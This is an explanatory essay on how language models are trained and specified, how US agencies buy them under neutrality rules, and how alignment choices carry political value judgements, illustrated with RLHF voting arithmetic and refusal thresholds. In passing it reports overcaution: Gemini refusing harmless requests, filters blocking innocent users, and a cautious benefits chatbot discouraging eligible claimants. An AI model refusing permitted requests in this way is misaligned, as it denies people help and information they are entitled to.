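# Political values in AI alignment and in government purchasing of AI

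## How a language model gets its behaviour and how a government buys one

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match a chosen target, such as a user's intent, a set of rules or a set of values. The people who build a system decide how it should answer, what it should refuse and whom it should serve, and others often disagree with them. Governments take part in these decisions as customers as well as lawmakers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and other governments set their own conditions for what they buy.

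A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Suppose a benefits agency wants to put one on its website as a chatbot. People will type questions such as "My hours were cut, can I still get help with food?", and the chatbot will answer before any staff member reads the exchange. The answer depends on up to three organisations: the company that trained the model, the firm that built the chatbot around it, and the agency itself.

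### From text prediction to an answer

A language model is first trained to predict text. The model developer (the company that trains the model) runs an enormous quantity of text through it. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. At the end of this stage, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about food, it might produce an answer, three more questions like those on a web forum, or a rule that lapsed ten years ago.

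Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that can hold a conversation. The developer first trains the model on example dialogues in which it supplies only one participant's lines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls that participant the "assistant".

Developers then train the model on preferences. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. For the question about food, one answer might be a flat yes, while the other gives the income limit, lists the documents to bring and suggests calling the local office. The raters may be people with written instructions, or another AI model with a written list of principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used such a list, with entries like choosing the least racist or sexist response. Nolan (2026) reported in January that the company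 was moving from the list to a document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants.

From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a single score. In the usual version, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises an answer's probability to about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training without one tends to produce high-scoring answers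 that read badly.

The raters' preferences end up spread across the model's weights, so nobody can simply delete one. Changing them takes new comparisons, more computing and another round of tests, and only someone who has the weights can do it. For most commercial models, that is only the developer, but anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which the company released in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise a model on their own infrastructure. An agency with the staff and hardware could retrain either one itself.

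### Specifications, prompts, filters and policies

Some developers also write down the behaviour that they are training towards. OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come from the company alone, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from the company, which may vary them by product or by the age of the user. Below these stand the instructions of the customer who builds an application, then those of the end user, and last the guidelines, which are defaults such as tone that context alone can displace. (OpenAI calls the customer who builds an application the "developer"; in federal documents the developer is the company that trained the model.)

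On the benefits website, the firm that builds the chatbot may instruct the model to discuss only benefits. A visitor cannot undo that instruction by asking for a poem, and the firm cannot lift a root rule. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version arranges the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

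OpenAI's models do not perfectly match their specification, by the company's own account. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how to produce it. The company usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models do, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally instil behaviour that contradicts the specification, and it can never cover every situation that users will bring. A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new circumstances. Rewriting the specification therefore takes some staff time, while bringing the model into line with it takes a round of post-training.

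*Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. An agency that buys a specialised version therefore cannot assume that the public document describes the model it bought.

The system prompt, a much lighter tool, is a set of standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The builder of the benefits chatbot might tell it to answer only from the agency's handbook, use plain language, never ask for a Social Security number, and give the telephone number when the handbook does not settle the case. An edit takes minutes and applies from the next question onward, though a careful builder will test it first. Model developers also use system prompts. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of its ChatGPT models, more conversational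 in a change it titled a "system prompt update". A customer may not see the developer's instructions, as OpenAI acknowledges that those who build on its models may not know that its own system messages exist, let alone what they contain.

Output filters are programs, separate from the model, that check an answer before it reaches the user. One might block any reply that contains a Social Security number. The model developer, the company that hosts the model and the builder of the chatbot may each run their own filters, and a user whose answer is blocked cannot tell whose filter blocked it.

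A usage policy sets out by contract what customers may do with a model. It does not change the model's weights, and the supplier can enforce it by closing a customer's account. A policy might forbid a government agency to let a chatbot decide claims without human review, even if the model would produce a decision when asked. People disagree about whether a government should have to accept such terms from a supplier.

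| Layer | Who can change it | What a change costs | What the agency can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Model developer | Most of all: a new training run on vast amounts of text | At most a summary |
| Post-training | Model developer; anyone with the skill and hardware, if the weights are open | Rater time, computing, new tests | Summaries and test scores |
| Behaviour specification | Model developer | Staff time for the text, training for the effect | The published version, if there is one |
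| Developer's system prompt | Model developer | Minutes, plus testing | Often nothing, unless the contract provides for it |
| Chatbot's system prompt | Builder or agency | Minutes, plus testing | Everything, if the contract provides for it |
| Output filters | Whoever runs the filter | From a change of settings to training a new filter | Blocked answers, seldom the rules behind them |
| Usage policy | Model developer, or both sides by negotiation | Lawyers' time | The full text |

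These layers also change without any action by the customer. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, the interface other firms use to build applications. An agency's chatbot can therefore start giving different answers unless the service or the contract fixes its version.

### From a presidential order to a contract

On 23 July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14319, which contains the two principles. It directs federal agencies, so it applies to a company only if the company signs a contract with one of them. The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. The office's director supplied them on 11 December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

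From that date, agencies must include contract terms on the principles in every solicitation or order for a large language model. They had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should also amend each existing contract before using an option to extend it. The memorandum covers the military departments but exempts national security systems. It lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

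Each agency then turns the memorandum into instructions for its own buyers. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, sets out the full sequence of steps and includes a ready-made contract clause. The department does not pay the kind of benefits described in the example, but its steps illustrate how an agency would buy the chatbot.

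During planning, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, records whether the purchase involves AI, and the office that wants the system assesses its likely impact. The department defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, access to essential services and critical government resources. A chatbot whose answer determines whether a claim goes forward would meet that definition, while one that only gives opening hours would not. A chatbot that tells people whether they probably qualify is harder to classify, since some people will give up because of its answer. For a high-impact system, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the contract is awarded. Lawyers and cybersecurity staff must also review the system, as must the privacy officer when personal data make that necessary.

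Next the agency publishes a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. In the department's version it states the intended use and its boundaries, sets minimum accuracy, and demands a plan for testing and reducing bias. Vought adds a minimum set of papers that every vendor must supply:

- the usage policy, which the original model developer typically drafts
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of such things as training, known risks and test scores
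- guides for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more when the use calls for it, and Vought mentions public-facing models as a possible case. These requests can cover system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, bias test results, any training done abroad, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as the weights.

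The agency then compares the offers and awards the contract. The contract makes the terms on the two principles "material" requirements, which ties them to the vendor's eligibility and payment. If the vendor breaches them, the agency has grounds to withhold money or end the contract.

Once the chatbot is running, the Department of Energy's clause requires the contractor to keep its bias tests up to date, recheck compliance every year, and give written notice before any material change to the model, its safety policies or its filters that is likely to affect the answers. The contractor also accepts that the outputs are advisory and do not replace human judgement in decisions with legal effect.

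If the government finds a material failure, it sends the contractor written notice and sets a period in which the contractor must correct the problem at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't, the agency can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations, or terminate the contract. Vought wants contracts to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. Such a termination puts the contractor at fault, and ordinary federal purchasing rules can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement.

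### Buying from a firm that did not train the model

The contractor is often not the model developer. Vought observes that agencies commonly get models through resellers and other intermediaries, or from integrators that offer a model as part of a larger product.

The reasons are mostly practical and predate AI. Selling to the federal government means accepting its contract terms, pricing rules and security reviews, and some firms specialise in this. Many hold standing contracts with terms already negotiated, such as the Schedules of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. An agency can place an order under one of these far faster than it can negotiate a new contract with a company that has never sold to it. The intermediary also handles paperwork for the model developer and brings in customers. The benefits agency has little use for a bare model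 and needs a system that works with its handbook, its website and perhaps its case records, which is what integrators build.

Such a firm normally has the right to provide access to the model but does not have the weights. It can write the chatbot's system prompt, choose which documents the model consults, add a filter or swap in a different model, but it cannot redo the post-training. Suppose visitors complain that the chatbot keeps telling people they probably do not qualify when many of them do. If a clumsy sentence in the firm's prompt is the cause, the firm can fix it the same afternoon. If the cause is in post-training, perhaps because raters consistently rewarded caution, the firm can add an instruction to counteract it and hope the model complies, or ask the model developer for help. Vought concedes that both the information available and the scope for changing the product depend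 on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the intermediary.

Contract drafters try to close this gap with "flow-down" terms, which require a contractor to impose the government's conditions on its own suppliers. The Department of Energy's clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, and a contractor that adapts someone else's model must, on request, report what it changed and how the change should affect the model's behaviour. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) advised contractors to hold model developers by contract to the same documentation duties the contractors would owe the government.

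GSA has proposed a clause on the handling of government data that would apply throughout the supply chain. According to PubKGroup's summary, it distinguishes between developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, its duties would reach companies that may have no part in the prime contract, which is the one the government signs. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal vendors, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

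Flow-down works only if the model developer agrees to it. A reseller that brings in a small share of a large developer's revenue has little bargaining power. If the developer declines, the reseller can offer the agency a different model, stay out of the competition, or sign anyway and accept the risk of a promise that only the developer can keep.

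## What makes a choice about AI behaviour political

A model developer makes thousands of decisions before any agency sees its product, and most of them would not be controversial outside the company. Three definitions help identify the ones that would be.

An engineering choice, or technical choice, is a decision about how to reach a target that somebody has already set, such as how to split a training run across thousands of chips. A value choice is a decision about how a system should behave that facts and engineering alone do not settle. When it is unclear whether a visitor to the benefits website qualifies, the chatbot can encourage an application, which takes staff time, or warn that it will probably fail, which leads some people to miss out on money they were due. Statistics can measure both effects but cannot settle which matters more. A political choice is a value choice on which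 people reasonably disagree and which its makers apply to others who had no part in making it. People disagree reasonably when they know the same facts, think about them in good faith and still reach different answers. Someone who tells a chatbot at home to be blunt makes a value choice but hardly a political one, since nobody else has to live with it.

A technical decision can also be political. To keep a model's answers readable, an engineer chooses how heavily to penalise it during training for drifting from the starting model. The size of this penalty also affects how often the model gives an answer that only a minority of raters preferred. No measurement can settle how often it should give such answers, people in the minority may reasonably object to the engineer's choice, and that choice affects every user.

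Calling a choice political means that outsiders may fairly ask who made it and by what process. It does not imply wrongdoing, since legislatures regularly make political choices and some of them are good.

### Machines and power

The idea that technical decisions distribute power is much older than language models. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the classic statement of it in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and the activities that take place within them. Winner's best-known example is about 200 bridges over the parkways of Long Island. By Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach.

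The example now looks weak. Joerges (1999) objected in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that American parkways barred buses almost everywhere, that other roads and a railway served Long Island, and that the evidence for Moses's motive rests on two interviews in a biography. But Winner's argument does not depend on bad intent, as his example of the mechanical tomato harvester shows. Developed by researchers at the University of California, the machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it sold for more than $50,000 and only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as output rose, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Winner stresses that nobody has argued that this was a plot.

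Post-training can also have political effects that nobody intended. If raters follow an instruction to prefer cautious answers, the benefits chatbot may talk eligible people out of applying, even though no one at the developer, the firm or the agency wanted to cut the number of claimants. Winner compares new technologies to acts of legislation because early choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. People usually decide first whether to adopt a technology, and then what features it should have. An agency that buys a finished model has full control only over whether to adopt it.

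Winner's notion of politics includes even arrangements that nobody disputes. If we also require reasonable disagreement, it includes only cases in which someone can fairly complain that others overruled them.

### From a target to a political choice

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought this question to alignment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates a technical problem, how to make a system reliably follow some set of values, from a normative one, which values those should be. The case for calling the normative problem political has four premises:

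1. Training needs a target.
2. Facts and engineering do not pick the target.
3. Reasonable people disagree about what it should be.
4. The developer applies the result to people who did not choose it.

If all four premises hold, the choice of target is political by definition, so anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject at least one premise. Each premise faces a serious objection.

Training needs some target, since a reward model must score something. A developer might still hope to choose as little as possible by training the model to do what its user wants and leaving values to the user. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gave the standard definition for this approach: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator likes them is still aligned.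 Christiano later called this "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

This definition avoids many political questions. A developer needs no view on abortion to train a model that will write a speech for whichever side the user is on. But somebody still has to decide who counts as the operator. On the benefits website, the visitor wants money, the agency wants correct claims and short queues, and the firm that built the chatbot wants its contract renewed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from Anthropic, lists users, developers and humanity as possible answers and leaves the question open. OpenAI's ranking of instructions is one answer. Following a user's intent also does not protect other people. *Truthful AI* (2021) observes that a system could be perfectly aligned with a person who wants to deceive others.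 In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) complain that most technical discussion is about one person with one machine, and call for work on alignment with whole societies. Christiano's definition does not really conflict with that project, because it expressly sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right.

Gabriel argues that even if a model learns values from data about what people do and say, somebody must still choose the data and decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths and fanatics. What people do is also weak evidence of what they ought to do. A more practical argument against calling these choices political is that many of them concern safety and so belong to experts, just as engineers decide without a vote how much weight a bridge must carry.

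The comparison is fair for part of the work. How dangerous a given answer is, and how often a filter catches it, are factual questions on which a chemist's judgment should count for more than a voter's. But suppose one filter setting stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests and blocks 50 of every 10,000 innocent ones, while a stricter setting stops 99 and blocks 800. Tests can establish those four numbers, but they can't determine which setting is better. Someone has to decide whether stopping nine more dangerous requests in every 100 justifies blocking 750 more innocent ones in every 10,000, from people such as students, farmers and novelists. Calling the filter a safety measure doesn't settle that. Winner noticed that such discussions often end with an appeal to practical necessity, in the retort "that's no way to run a railroad". The appeal is sometimes sound, and Winner grants that an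 atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command. But the person making the appeal has to show that it is sound in the particular case.

The premise about disagreement draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that free people will continue to hold different but reasonable views of how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Gabriel therefore concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moralities can accept as fair, and calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical". But people also agree about a lot. Almost everyone condemns murder, fraud and torture. Human rights have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, who support them for different reasons. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) goes further and proposes five basic values, which it relates to human nature, as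 the foundation for every more specific rule.

Shared morality keeps a large class of requests from being political, probably including most of what a model flatly refuses, but it settles little beyond those. Gabriel notes that rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance on what a system should do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. One review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that these words meant different things in different sets. Companies had written the largest share of the sets, and Africa and South America were barely represented. A list of rights does not help with abortion, since one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a right over one's own body.

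The remaining claim is that developers apply their choices to people who did not make them. A defender of the market will say that customers do choose, just as readers who dislike a newspaper's known slant can buy another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for something related, many AI systems serving different ends, but with standards for each role that all the relevant stakeholders agree on. Letting customers choose between products does not secure that agreement.

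This objection succeeds or nearly succeeds for a person picking an app at home, who can easily switch to a rival. Developers still "shape the option sets available", as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says of people who create technologies, and anyone who buys an app gets all its defaults together. Gabriel concedes that less powerful forms of AI may not need public endorsement. The objection is much weaker for the visitor to the benefits website, because the agency chose the chatbot and no other office pays the same benefit. It fails for people who are affected by the model but never use it, such as a claimant whose file an official has asked the model to summarise.

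Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that user intent and Anthropic's early formula of "helpful, honest and harmless" are both incomplete targets for alignment. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel adds that neither target takes seriously the need to justify a system to those it affects, and proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. Gabriel's earlier paper suggested three such processes: looking for principles that different moral traditions already support, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society, and holding democratic discussions and votes. Developers do not currently train models in any of these ways. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions, and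 conclude that none of them makes morally controversial outputs politically legitimate.

### Sixty raters against forty

Human feedback does, however, contain a voting rule of a kind, and a small example brings it out. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about abortion. Sixty always prefer answer A and forty always prefer answer B. The reward model's formula, given earlier, is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If g is the gap between the two scores, fitting these raters requires

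0.6 = 1 / (1 + e^−g), so e^g = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and g = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Training then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − c × drift

Here c is the size of the penalty. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and it is zero if they have not moved. When training finds the exact maximum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward / c), a standard result that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and c is 0.1, then

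P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g / c)) = 1 / (1 + e^−4.05) ≈ 0.983

The raters favoured A by odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. The forty raters who wanted B now get it in fewer than two replies out of a hundred. With other penalties the trained model gives answer A this often:

| Penalty c | If 60% of raters prefer A | If 51% of raters prefer A |
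|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the case in the bottom right-hand corner to show how a bare majority can silence everyone else. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) The result also depends on what the starting model absorbed from its original text. If that model had produced A only 1% of the time, the same raters and a penalty of 0.1 would bring A to just 37%.

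The rule is close to winner-takes-all majority voting when there are two answers and a small penalty. With more than two answers, the result can differ from majority voting. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting every pairwise win, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes top although three of the five people like blue best.

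One can defend that outcome, since nobody ranked red last. Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable, though its critics say it favours bland ones. But many developers first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this produces a different rule, named after Copeland, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote. Blue beats both rivals by three to two, so it now wins instead of red.

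Treating disagreement as noise makes sense when there is a right answer. If 40% of raters misremember the income limit for food assistance, a chatbot should not get it wrong 40% of the time. On abortion, it discards a real division of opinion, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. Sixty raters who always choose A and forty who always choose B produce the same record as a hundred who each choose A 60% of the time. The record also omits how strongly raters feel, so a mild preference among the sixty outweighs a serious objection among the forty.

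Xiao and colleagues cite large disagreement rates, 23% and 37%, among trained raters in two well-known projects. They propose a different penalty that encourages varied answers and in theory makes the model reproduce the raters' split. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch with that split by 29% and 41%. This method is fairer for some questions but worse for the income limit, so a developer who can use either method faces another value choice.

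Real training is more complicated than the example. A reward model scores millions of answers with one set of weights, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple class of such models can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. When raters follow written principles, whoever writes the principles and settles conflicts between them makes part of the decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for training on preferences defines a collective decision rule over the model's possible behaviours. The company picks the raters, who act as the electorate, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that their preferences go on to determine the model's behaviour globally.

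### Four cases

Units of measurement are the easy case. If the goal is an answer the user will understand, choosing between miles and kilometres is mostly an engineering problem, and the user's location or last message usually settles it. Choosing a default when there is no clue is still a value choice, but it matters little and the user can easily reverse it. The choice could become political in a country that was arguing over whether to adopt the metric system.

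Refusing to give instructions for a bomb is a value choice, because the judgement that people should not build bombs does not follow from chemistry. The developer also applies the refusal to everyone. The choice is still not political, since hardly anyone reasonably disagrees with it. Making the refusal hold up against clever rewording is an engineering task. Reasonable people do disagree about how much a model should tell a student about oxidisers, so that choice is political.

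How a model answers questions about abortion is a political choice in typical cases as well as borderline ones. The model may argue for one side, set out both or decline to discuss it, and each policy has thoughtful opponents. The developer cannot avoid choosing, because the model will do something when a user asks. The engineering task of getting the model to follow the policy consistently comes only after that choice.

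Google's tuning of its Gemini image generator is the most public example of a choice that mixes all three. In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures got images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943 and American founders who were not white. Google suspended the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

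On that account, the pictures of the founders were an engineering failure. What those men looked like is a matter of fact, Google missed its own target, and better testing could have prevented the error. The decision to show a range of people when someone asks for "a doctor" was political, and testing would not have settled it. Its defenders can say that an untuned model repeats the skew of its training pictures, so leaving it alone is also a choice, and that Google has users in every country. Its critics can say that a company should not correct a user's picture of the world, and that the failure suggests the team did not worry about both kinds of error, since it would then have tested for both. President Trump's order of July 2025 sides with the critics and cites the episode, without naming Google, as a case of ideology put before accuracy.

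## How far value choices can be separated from engineering choices

In the Gemini case, observers could say afterwards which decision was political and which was a technical failure. A more ambitious idea is that people can divide the two kinds of decision in advance and give them to different organisations. This separation thesis has three parts:

1. One party sets the values that a system should follow.
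2. Another party builds the system to follow them.
3. The builder need make no further value choices.

A customer can obviously ask for a kind of behaviour, and a builder can try to supply it. The third part of the thesis, that the customer's order can be complete enough to leave the builder only engineering choices, is controversial. If it is right, a government could write its values into a contract and any competent firm could build to them, whatever the politics of its staff. Otherwise, a government that picks a supplier also picks some values that are not in the contract.

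### The case for separation

The training methods themselves are politically neutral. A reward model fits whatever the raters chose, so a developer who replaces the raters gets a different model from the same program. Researchers have done much the same with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes fine-tuning identical models on two sets of examples, one written to sound like American conservatives and the other like American liberals. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models much better at distinguishing positions that lie close together on the political spectrum. The engineers in both projects needed to know how to train a model, but someone else could have chosen the positions.

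Customers can also set behaviour themselves through the system prompt, and larger models seem to make better use of such instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) had models answer a questionnaire in character as people with various political views, who were described either briefly or in detail. Models with fewer than eight billion weights responded the same way to both kinds of description, while larger ones used the extra detail. If that pattern holds, customers will be able to set behaviour more precisely as models improve.

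A distinction from economics also supports the thesis. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal given to the system left out something Mark cared about. If Mark doesn't mind, the system has done what its operator wanted and the failure is social, even though the software and its effects are the same. Engineers therefore seem to face the question of whether a machine does what its operator wants, while whether the operator ought to want it looks like a separate question for laws, markets and social norms.

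Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into working out the goal, conveying it to the system and getting the system to carry it out, but they warn that in practice these steps "cannot be cleanly separated from each other". One of their examples suggests why. Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program uses names, addresses and colleges as proxies for it. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of implementation, but Ted cannot fix it by engineering alone. An address may reveal both an applicant's race and the length of their commute, so Ted has to decide whether the program may use it, which an instruction to avoid bias does not settle.

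### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

An old argument in the philosophy of science generalises Ted's problem. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk, a term that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits to Carl Hempel.

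A refusal filter faces the same choice with every request. Suppose the filter estimates a probability p that answering a request would cause harm. Let cH be the cost of answering a harmful request and cR the cost of refusing a harmless one, and count correct decisions as free. Answering then has an expected cost of p × cH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cR. Refusing is better when

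p × cH > (1 − p) × cR, which rearranges to p > cR / (cR + cH)

The threshold for refusing is 0.10 if a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad. A filter that scores a request at 0.30 should therefore refuse it in the first case and answer it in the second, even though the request and the evidence about it are the same. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 9 and a wrong refusal as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 2.7 from answering and 0.7 from refusing. If both count as 1, the expected loss is 0.3 from answering and still 0.7 from refusing.

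An engineer has to set a threshold for a classifier even without considering how bad each kind of error is. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) describes a program that predicts prostate cancer whenever its estimated probability reaches 0.5. That threshold is a natural default, but it makes sense only if missing a cancer is exactly as bad as a false alarm, which few patients would accept.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever must act on it. People may use the same finding for different purposes. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, for instance, and no single standard of proof suits both. On Jeffrey's view, the filter's engineer should deliver the score of 0.30 and let the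 agency set the threshold. Suppliers can build filters this way, and the approach is attractive because p in the formula is a matter of fact, while the two costs are matters of value.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.30 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.30, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Suppose an engineer finds that 6 of 50 similar past requests were harmful, which gives a score of 0.12. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.24. If the threshold is 0.50, the engineer can stop there, because the filter should answer the request at any rate in that range. If the threshold is 0.10, the true rate could be on either side of it, and the engineer should probably collect more data. So the engineer cannot tell when to stop collecting evidence without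 knowing how bad each kind of error would be. Jeffrey's defenders can say that the engineer should ask the agency for that information first, or report the whole range instead of a single figure. Both are reasonable answers when there is one number to estimate.

They are less convincing against a later version of the argument. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that scientists make risky judgements long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is dioxin research, in which pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a cancer rate.

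Filters depend on similar classifications, because they are trained on thousands of past requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose that out of 100 requests like the one above, 30 are clearly harmful, 45 are clearly harmless and 25 are doubtful. If the labellers mark the doubtful requests as harmless, the filter will give the request a score of 0.30. If they are told to play safe and mark them as harmful, the score will be 0.55, and the filter will refuse the request even at a threshold of 0.50. The agency may believe that it has given equal weight to refusing harmless requests and allowing harmful ones, but it cannot tell from the score that the labellers have already put extra weight on the second error.

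Value choices are also hard to separate from the interpretation of test results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes from data and did poorly. If readers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may miss chances to improve their policies, but the opposite error may lead governments to rely on algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help. How much evidence readers should want before drawing either conclusion depends on which error would be worse.

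If the third part of the thesis means that a customer can state all the relevant values at the start and then take no further part, the argument from inductive risk refutes it. The argument does not refute a weaker version, in which the builder identifies each value choice as it comes up and refers it to the customer. The obstacles to this version are mostly practical. There are thousands of these choices, many of them look like routine technical settings, and someone at the agency would have to decide each one.

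### Training for truth and political lean

Even if a builder left every value choice to the customer, the model could end up with values that neither of them chose. A model uses the same weights for all its answers, so training aimed at one kind of answer may change others.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model that learns to prefer true statements also comes to prefer the statements of one political side. They used four collections of correct and incorrect statements as training data: scientific facts, facts about particular people and things from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw false answers from models, and about 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They trained reward models in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, on each collection,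 and repeated every combination five times with different splits of the data. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was instructed to keep their style and length similar.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score, and the gap was usually larger in larger models. Political content in the training data does not obviously explain this, because Fulay and colleagues found it in only about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. To check whether the models had merely picked up on style, such as false statements using "not" more often, they also trained a crude model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for the simple facts but not for the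 other three collections.

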